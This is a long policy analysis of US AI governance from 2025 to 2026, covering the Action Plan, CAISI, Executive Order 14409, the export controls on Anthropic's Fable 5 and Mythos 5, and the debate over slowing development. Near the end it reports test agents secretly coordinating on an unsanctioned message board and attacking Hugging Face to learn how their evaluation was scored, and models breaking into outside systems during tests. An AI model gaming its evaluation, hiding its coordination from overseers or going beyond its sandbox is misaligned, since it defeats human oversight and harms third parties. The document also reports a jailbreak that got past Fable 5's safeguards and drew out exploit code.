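More than 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris summit's declaration, but the United States did not. The refusal alone is weak evidence of the US position on frontier models. The signatories pledged to make AI open, inclusive, ethical and safe, to reduce digital divides, and to protect gender equality and linguistic diversity. Britain also declined to sign, complaining that the text lacked practical clarity and did too little about national security. A government could refuse because it wanted more caution or because it wanted less, and Vance's speech showed that the United States wanted less.

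The United States took a clearer position at the United Nations Security Council's debate on AI on 24 September 2025. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that his government totally rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally or govern it worldwide, as Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* and others reported. Several countries disagreed. In the United Nations transcript, Panama's foreign minister calls for an international regulatory framework. Sierra Leone's foreign minister argues that the world needs one because a few countries and private companies hold so much of the power over AI.

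The next day the UN opened its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes it as a platform for annual discussions on subjects including safe development and gaps between national rules. A discussion forum cannot control anybody's AI, so Kratsios was objecting mainly to what it might become. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* criticised the administration for rejecting the whole idea of global governance, and Axios (2025) warned that if AI causes a disaster, the United States may not be part of any global agreement on how to deal with it.

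Kratsios repeated the message in New Delhi in February 2026, at the fourth summit in the series. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He mostly offered American technology. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists new financing for buyers, Peace Corps volunteers to help install AI in public services, and a plan to include other countries' AI companies in American export packages. He stressed the danger that developing countries were adopting AI too slowly.

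Yet this time the United States signed the summit's declaration, as did China and the European Union. Brookings concludes from the text's references to voluntary, non-binding frameworks that Washington may accept soft cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. That fits the record. The legal position had barely moved since 2023, because the Bletchley Declaration that Biden's government signed was not binding either. The subject changed more, from warnings of catastrophic harm from the most capable models at Bletchley to spreading the benefits of AI widely in Delhi.

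### The AI Action Plan

The White House published the Action Plan on 23 July 2025, after a public consultation. Kratsios signed it together with David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the plan's recommendations under 30 headings.

Most of the proposals aim to speed up AI development and adoption. The White House asked agencies to find and repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funds. It also wanted a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations and settlements under Biden, to remove any that unduly burdened AI. Data centres would get faster environmental permits and sites on federal land. Like Furman in 2016, the White House thought the country had too little AI. It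 saw slow adoption by large organisations as the bottleneck and called for a "try-first" culture across industry.

The White House wrote that whether to release a model openly is "fundamentally up to the developer", but it encouraged open release, arguing that startups and researchers need open models and that American ones could become a global standard. It did not mention in that passage that an open model cannot be recalled once released. In 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency had recommended monitoring the risks of open models. Its new task was to help small businesses adopt them.

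The cautious passages are shorter, but the White House concedes a good deal in them. It accepts that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", through cyberattacks and through chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It recommends that CAISI work with developers to test frontier models for these risks. It treats the American lead in the AI race as a reason for testing, because the dangers found in American models are a preview of what adversaries will soon have.

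The White House also admits that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given answer. It proposes a programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a system within set limits) and robustness (resisting attempts to trick it). The main reason it gives is military: commanders cannot rely on an unpredictable system when lives are at stake. The same research would also help anyone worried about AI escaping human control.

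The firmest cautious measure concerns biology. Some companies make DNA to order, and an attacker could use them to obtain parts of a dangerous virus. The White House wanted every institution with federal research funding to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and it asked for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

The five questions from the first section separate the two strands.

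| Question | Speed and deregulation | Cautious passages |
|---|---|---|
| What would it slow? | Nothing in American AI; the aim is faster building and adoption | Some purchases of synthetic DNA; no American training run or release |
| Which risk? | Losing the race, over-regulation, ideological bias | Weapons, cyberattacks, compromised foreign models, unreliable military AI |
| What triggers action? | A rule or state law that hinders AI | For testing, no fixed threshold; for DNA, an order from a federally funded institution |
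| Who bears the burden of proof? | Whoever wants to keep the rule | The government for AI models; the buyer and supplier for DNA |
| Does it bind? | Agencies through later orders; states through funding | Developers take part by choice; DNA buyers must comply to keep federal money |

The plan also contains measures to slow foreign developers. The White House wanted new export controls on components of chipmaking machines and suggested location checks on advanced chips to catch smuggling. This continues Biden's 2022 policy.

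The two strands are compatible as long as the tests find nothing alarming. If CAISI found that a model could help an amateur make a weapon, nothing in the plan would let officials block the model's release. Biden's order did not let them do so either, but it at least required the company to report its test results. Screening DNA orders is a good safeguard partly because it does not depend on the model, so it works equally well against someone using a foreign or open one.

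Observers disagreed about how much the plan's cautious passages mattered. ARI, an advocacy group, identified six areas in which the plan would increase oversight and reduce risk, and described interpretability and control research as central to it, though it objected to the limits on funding for states. ARI overstates the role of this research, which is one heading out of 30 and comes with no budget. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025) criticised the plan for not addressing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, meaning systems that match or far exceed human abilities. This criticism is fair, because although the White House promised in the plan's introduction to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks", the dangers it spelled out come mainly from people misusing models or from foreign governments. Biden's order, by contrast, had listed evading human control among the abilities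 that made a model dangerous.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In June 2025, shortly before the White House chose it to test frontier models, Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In his announcement he complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation for too long, and he made the centre industry's main point of contact in government for testing.

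Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. This is narrower than a precautionary approach, which would also address harms that nobody has yet demonstrated. He also told it to guard American companies against burdensome regulation by foreign governments, a task that has little to do with the safety work the old institute was named for.

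The Action Plan also gave CAISI the job of looking for hidden backdoors in adversaries' models, comparing their abilities with those of American models, and studying whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reporting that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on the American models it tested. Such a finding is useful to anyone choosing a model, and it also helps American companies sell theirs.

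Testing of American models continued under the voluntary agreements of 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both described security flaws that CAISI's testers had found in their systems and the companies had then fixed. Brookings notes that CAISI also still convened the international network of safety institutes. In February 2026 its parent agency, NIST, started an initiative on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and the White House presented this as a way to give the public confidence in them. The renaming changed officials' stated purpose for testing more than the tests themselves. Like the institute it replaced, CAISI had no power to hold back a model.

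### The order against state laws

Once the reporting duties Biden had imposed were gone, the states became the most likely source of binding safety rules for frontier developers. The White House was fairly restrained about this in the Action Plan. It wanted to withhold AI funding from states with burdensome rules, but said the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws".

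Trump went further on 11 December 2025, after Congress had declined to override state AI laws. In an order published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". He gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force whose sole job would be to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify the state laws it considered onerous.

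States with such laws could lose the money left over from a federal broadband programme after paying for the networks. Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. Trump also asked the federal communications and trade regulators to consider whether federal standards could override state ones.

None of this repeals a state law. Pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law, needs a valid federal statute or a rule based on one, and an executive order is neither. The immediate effect was that state legislatures considering safety bills had to weigh the chance of a federal lawsuit and the loss of broadband money, even if they expected to win in court.

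The administration's main complaint, that companies cannot sensibly follow 50 different sets of rules, has some merit for frontier models, since a developer trains one model for the whole country. But it supports a single national rule of any strictness, and Trump wanted a "minimally burdensome" one. He told Sacks and Kratsios to draft legislation that would override conflicting state laws except on some subjects, including child safety and states' own use of AI. He allowed for further exceptions but did not name frontier safety as one.

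In New Delhi that February, Kratsios called both regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity" and said the administration was working with Congress on a national framework. The White House published its recommendations in March 2026. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and advised against creating a new federal regulator, preferring existing agencies and industry-led standards. It also wanted national security agencies to have enough technical skill to understand what frontier models can do, and to plan with developers for any dangers.

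## April to August 2026: government review and export controls for new models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Weeks earlier, the White House had advised Congress against creating a new AI regulator. By the end of June the Commerce Department had forced two American models off the market, and the government had asked a second company to hold back another model.

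### What Mythos could do

In a few weeks of testing, Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. It found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

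Anthropic stood to gain from calling its model powerful, but there was other evidence for the claim. The maintainers of all three programs patched the flaws. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Anthropic's model in tests by OpenAI and by Britain's AI Security Institute.

A model like this helps both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It hoped that this arrangement, which it called Project Glasswing, would let them fix flaws in their software before similar models spread.

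In April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting to warn them about Mythos, according to *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026). Kahn cited press reports that the White House also stopped Anthropic from giving the model to more companies, and called this an ad hoc licensing process for a single model. Officials did not give the same scrutiny to OpenAI's limited-access programme for GPT-5.5.

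The administration could do all this without accepting the precautionary principle, because Anthropic had just demonstrated a risk and Lutnick had already told CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable ones.

### The draft that Trump withdrew

By May the White House was preparing an executive order that would give the government an early look at models like Mythos. Departments argued over who should do the testing. Commerce wanted to keep the work at CAISI, which already had testing agreements with the leading developers. The intelligence agencies also wanted to do the testing, and they had classified information and hacking expertise that CAISI's staff often lacked.

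Officials also disagreed about how strong the order should be. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's, which would have been close to the strong precautionary rule that Sachs defends. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, replied on social media that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers", but she still wanted an order. According to Tech Policy Press, Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross saw Mythos as a national security emergency, while Sacks and his allies in venture capital saw it as a competitive asset that needed protection.

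The resulting draft was much milder than Hassett's idea. Developers could choose to give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before releasing them to trusted partners, and the text disclaimed any licensing requirement. Most of the rest directed agencies to strengthen their own defences. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) judged the draft about as modest as a written government intervention could be.

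Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of the heads of the leading AI companies. The White House cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the text, that the United States was leading China, and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead".

Accounts conflict over who changed Trump's mind. Politico reported that Sacks, who had left his White House post in March but still advised the president, called Trump that morning and surprised White House staff. He had told them earlier in the week that he would not oppose the plan. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also made last-minute calls. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) also reported that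 both men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor added that the plan's opponents had won over officials at the National Economic Council and members of Vance's staff.

Musk called the story false, saying that he still did not know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Meta said the same about Zuckerberg. The timing of those two conversations remains uncertain because the reports rest largely on unnamed sources and the denials come from people with a reason to play down their influence. The evidence that Sacks intervened is much stronger.

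Trump may not have needed much persuading. An unnamed source told Axios that the order was delayed mainly because he "just hates regulation". The source also called the order "just something doomers wanted", a phrase that Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, later attributed to Sacks.

Sacks reportedly objected that a voluntary review could turn into licensing in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. But Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they supported the draft, although technology companies had also pushed to cut the 90 days to 14.

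### What changed by 2 June

Twelve days later Trump signed a nearly identical text. The main change was a shorter review period, 30 days instead of 90. Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross had revived the proposal despite initial resistance from Sacks, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.

According to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks secured the shorter period and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory. The source also said that he and Hassett's deputy, Ryan Baasch, pushed for the clause that disclaims licensing. That clause was already in the leaked May draft, so it cannot explain why Trump signed in June after refusing in May. Commerce also made a small gain. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that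 the final text brings in the department through the director of NIST (CAISI's parent agency), whom the earlier draft did not mention in that passage.

NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* reported that Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because AI companies could now comply without delaying new models. It would also lighten the government's workload. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, had pointed out that developers recently released six models in three months. At that rate, examiners would have about six models to review at any time if they kept each for 90 days, and about two if they kept each for 30. However, the Congressional Research Service warned that the review might be too short to identify some risks.

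According to Sacks, the negotiators had also agreed that the order would cover only models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not routine upgrades. The order does not include this limit, and whether it applies in practice depends on how the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a system for reviewing frontier models, in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department.

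To define which models count, Section 3(a) requires the agencies to develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of how well a model can carry out or support cyber operations, and to fix the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, Trump's science adviser and the head of CISA, according to the text in the Federal Register. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help an amateur make a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. Because the tests are secret, a developer cannot work out alone whether its next model will qualify.

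Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), a company can therefore ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets the definition. If it does, the company can give officials access "for a period of up to 30 days before they plan to release" it to other trusted partners, with protections for confidential information and intellectual property.

The 30 days end when a company releases the model to its partners, although WIRED and others described them as coming before a public release. Trump set no limit on how long the partner stage may last, so if a company gives partners a model 60 days before everyone else, the government could have it 90 days before the public does.

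The last part of section 3(b) lets companies "collaborate with" the government in choosing the trusted partners. The aim is to get strong defensive tools to those who most need them. Another section of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the plan but warned that it would let officials favour some companies over others, because those left out may be less prepared for new kinds of attack. The arrangement gives the NSA early access to the best hacking tools, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the agencies are to study offensive as well as defensive uses.

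Section 3 does not specify what officials should do if a model scores alarmingly high on the benchmark. They can warn the company and help its partners prepare, but the order gives them no power to delay the release.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Trump 
ruled out only section 3 as a legal basis for licensing; he did not forbid licensing itself, and in section 5 he preserved every power that departments already had under other laws. Commerce used one of those powers, its control over exports, ten days later.

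Biden's 2023 reporting rule was compulsory and covered more risks than Trump's order, but it required companies only to submit reports. Trump's order is voluntary and covers only cyber risks, but under it the government asks companies for access to the model itself and a say in who uses it next. Biden's officials also obtained access to models, through separate voluntary agreements, but did not help choose the early customers.

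The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a fact sheet issued with the order, contrasts it with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". The contrast accurately describes the order's legal force. Critics doubted the order for opposite reasons. Senator Bernie Sanders said that it was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans, and he was right about the text. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the idea that such schemes are voluntary a "continuing fiction", which better anticipated what happened next.

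### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two products built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners for defensive work. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to keep both products from every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

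Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the company then cut off all users, including Americans. The letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as a French student in Boston.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation normally needed for a new rule. Just Security notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time anyone had enforced export controls on access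 to an AI model.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions that Commerce cited. The first, a regulation on military intelligence, applies to users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, so it is an odd basis for an order covering every foreign national. The second, part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

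Both leave open whether using a chatbot counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's country. But someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, and the model weights stay on the servers. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

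Commerce's best reply would probably be that foreign companies can train a rival model on the answers, a process called distillation. A good counterexample in the law review's essay is that the deemed-export rule does not cover the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein considered another theory, that particular answers could be controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. He found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. However, the letter restricted the models as a whole, whatever users asked.

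Two other facts weaken Commerce's legal case. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered remote access. In May 2025 Trump's Commerce Department rescinded a Biden rule that put model weights on the control list. Commerce could defend controls on the weights fairly easily, but controls on ordinary use are legally doubtful. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the letter on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

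### How dangerous was the flaw?

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick's justification was that foreign military intelligence services might use the models. A discovery at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, prompted the letter. Researchers there had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

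Sacks, giving the government's side, said that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable, and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, but the company had refused. On this account, the controls were a reluctant last resort. Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws.

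Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight could write the same demonstration attack. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so other experts with the Amazon report could check it. If the result is right, the letter did not keep this ability from anyone, including China.

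Officials could still reasonably have worried that a small hole in Fable 5's safeguards might lead to a larger one. Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, so only the safeguards kept the public from using a much stronger hacking tool. Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole range of dangerous abilities. No tester had yet found one after thousands of hours of trying, some of it by the government.

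This worry implies a standard that would be hard to meet, because every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic argued that if one such jailbreak were enough for a recall, nobody could release a new frontier model. Recalling models on that basis would be the strictest form of the precautionary principle, but there is no sign that the administration meant to do so generally. It reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities.

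A ban on foreign nationals was also a poor remedy for a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while the company's foreign engineers could not have helped fix it. The order reduced the risk mainly because Anthropic had to restrict more people than the order covered.

### How the models came back

Commerce eased the controls on Mythos 5 on 26 June. It removed the licence requirement for the organisations listed in an attachment to its letter, and for their foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press. Anthropic described the organisations as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. A Commerce spokesman said the department had worked to ensure that America "remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security", according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the controls until 30 June, when Commerce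 lifted them for both models. It went back on sale on 1 July.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

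Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and provide computing power for government research. It presented some of these commitments as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation. But it made the promises while its main product was off the market, which put it in a weak position to bargain. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

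### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, the day Commerce eased the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6. It had shown the government the model and its launch plans in advance. At the government's request, it limited the first release to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The Center for American Progress quotes both statements and cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

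The public therefore waited at least 12 days longer than OpenAI had intended. This shows that a voluntary review can cause delay, and OpenAI accepted the delay without any public sign of a legal order. Sacks had predicted that the 30-day review would let companies comply without delaying their models, but this was not a strict test of his prediction because the framework was not due until August and officials were improvising.

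By July officials had a say in who could use Anthropic's strongest model, and perhaps OpenAI's. The Commerce Department had approved a list of organisations for Mythos 5, and Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. OpenAI said only that it had shared the names of its GPT-5.6 partners with the government, so officials may have approved each partner or may only have known who was on the list.

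The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August, roughly on time, but declined to publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed questions outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Someone in the technology industry had raised the question about foreign governments with Axios in May, because allied countries run their own safety tests.

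Officials have good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since a detailed list of dangerous hacking tasks would help attackers and let developers train their models to score below the threshold. This reason doesn't apply to the review procedure, because officials could publish the deadlines, the grounds for asking a company to wait and how they choose partners without revealing any test questions.

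### Is it licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the whole sequence of events amounts to de facto licensing, though it accepts that no single step does. It says the June controls served as a threat that is implicit in every later request to a developer.

The description was literally true for Anthropic between 12 and 30 June. The Commerce Department had imposed a licence requirement, and it wrote in a letter of 26 June that "a license will no longer be required" for the listed organisations.

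OpenAI's reasons for agreeing to wait have to be inferred. It may have thought the request reasonable or wanted to keep good relations with a large customer. It may also have feared that refusing would lead to an order, since it had just seen a competitor lose its newest products overnight. Sacks's account strengthens that inference, because he said officials first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model and imposed the controls after it refused. Any developer could learn from this that the government might turn a request into an order within days.

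The White House denied that it was creating a licensing system. Its fact sheet repeats the disclaimer in section 3(c) of the order, and a spokeswoman, Liz Huston, described the order as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Both statements describe the order correctly, but they were made in early June, before Commerce imposed the export controls, so they don't resolve objections based on those controls. The Center for American Progress calls the administration's actions a stark contradiction of the order. That is an overstatement, because section 3(c) never limited Commerce's export powers, although it did give companies a misleading idea of what to expect.

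On balance, "de facto licensing" is a fair name for how the government treated the strongest new models in June and July. There is less evidence of a settled system, because the examples come from two companies over about a month, and officials had left GPT-5.5 largely alone. In some respects, the arrangement was worse than ordinary licensing. A drug company knows what evidence the Food and Drug Administration wants and can challenge a refusal in court, whereas Anthropic received a letter with no stated standard and no explanation of what would satisfy the department.

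The think tank is more worried about abuse. It imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence of any such abuse, and it accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. Its stronger point is that outsiders could not detect such abuse under a secret framework.

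### Caution, control or retaliation

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when Commerce sent the letter. It had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply-chain risk", in effect blacklisting it. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic.

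This history makes retaliation a serious possibility. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls, writing that "every passing day" showed the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out of its building. The department that imposed the controls gave the company no specific reason. It also did not restrict other developers' models that had the ability it was apparently worried about.

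Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after delivery was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

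Both rulings concern the Pentagon, and neither establishes why Commerce acted in June. The California ruling makes it more plausible that the administration would punish Anthropic, but several facts count against that explanation for the export controls. The report that prompted them came from Amazon, which loses money when Anthropic does. Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had fixed the reported problem. Wiles had met Amodei in the spring, and officials from several departments had worked with the company for weeks on the June order. Hostility toward Anthropic may have made officials quicker to choose a harsh measure, which would explain why they sent Anthropic a letter but made only a request to OpenAI. OpenAI had consulted the government before its launch, but so had Anthropic, which let officials test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release.

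Officials acted out of caution, because they had seen what Mythos could do and a partner they trusted had told them that the safeguards on its public version could fail. But caution does not explain why the administration treated similar models differently, or why it was willing to let the training of stronger ones continue without interference. On 5 June, a week before the letter, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to speed up their use of AI and make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

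The wish to control who has the strongest models fits more of the record. Officials limited access to Mythos in the spring, gave themselves a role in choosing trusted partners and learned the names of GPT-5.6's first users. The order in which they restored access to the two Anthropic products also fits this explanation. Commerce released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was more useful as a weapon, to a list of approved American organisations four days before it let the public have Fable 5.

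## September to December 2026: the White House answers calls to slow down

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, described the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how their evaluation was scored.

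By early September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Meta also disclosed a testing incident, Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

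In June, officials had worried about people misusing a model. These break-ins happened during developers' tests, without anyone asking for them, so a rule on who may use a finished model would not have prevented them. Preventing them would require some oversight of training and testing, which the administration had left to the companies.

Some people inside the industry wanted that oversight. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the government to build the means to control the pace of development, as Stanciuc reported. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis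 of Google DeepMind supported him.

### What Trump and his advisers replied

Trump answered the next day at his golf resort in Ireland, when a reporter asked whether the industry should slow down or be regulated. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," he said, but he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He wanted to keep the American lead over China because "whoever wins with AI wins". He named no guardrails and did not identify the negative forces, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

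Trump also suggested that winning the race would itself help with the risks. This has some merit, since a country with a comfortable lead can take time for testing. But the summer's break-ins came from American companies that were already ahead, so a lead doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it for testing.

On 14 September Trump was blunter, calling the industry's warnings "a hoax" in a phone call broadcast live at a conference where Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, was speaking. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," he said. On social media he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever requested rules that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

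Hassett, still the director of the National Economic Council, was calmer. He expected the officials responsible for cyber and science policy to meet that week to discuss next steps, and thought Trump would also want to hear from members of Congress. In the spring he had suggested a testing system like the Food and Drug Administration's. This time he mentioned only meetings, but his reply shows that the White House was treating the subject as open while the president was calling it a hoax.

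Sacks gave the fullest argument against the companies. He no longer held a White House post, so his view was not an official position. In posts on X on 13 September, quoted by Garekar, he said he would support any company that found its unreleased models frightening and chose to slow down. He told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He said Amodei's proposal smacked of regulatory capture, in which established firms obtain rules that hold back newer rivals.

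Trump and Sacks were both suspicious of the companies, but for conflicting reasons. Trump thought it absurd for an industry to request rules that would ruin it, whereas Sacks thought the leading firms would profit from the rules. Sacks's view is more plausible, but it applies to some rules much more than others. A costly licence would favour the leading firms, while a slowdown that applied only to the most advanced models would let smaller competitors catch up.

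Sacks added that the companies' motives were not purely altruistic, because they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. This supports his view that they have enough reason to be careful without new rules. But lawsuits deter a company less when the damage could exceed everything it owns. If releasing a model carries a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the developer has $100 billion to lose, the expected damage is $10 billion. The developer's own expected loss is at most $1 billion, so it may take a risk that the public would refuse.

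### Why a joint slowdown raises an antitrust problem

Sacks was right that any company may slow down alone. But if one of three equally advanced companies waits three months for better safeguards, it falls three months behind the other two and may lose customers and staff. Amodei wanted the companies to act together so that none would fall behind the others, which is why he asked Washington for an antitrust waiver.

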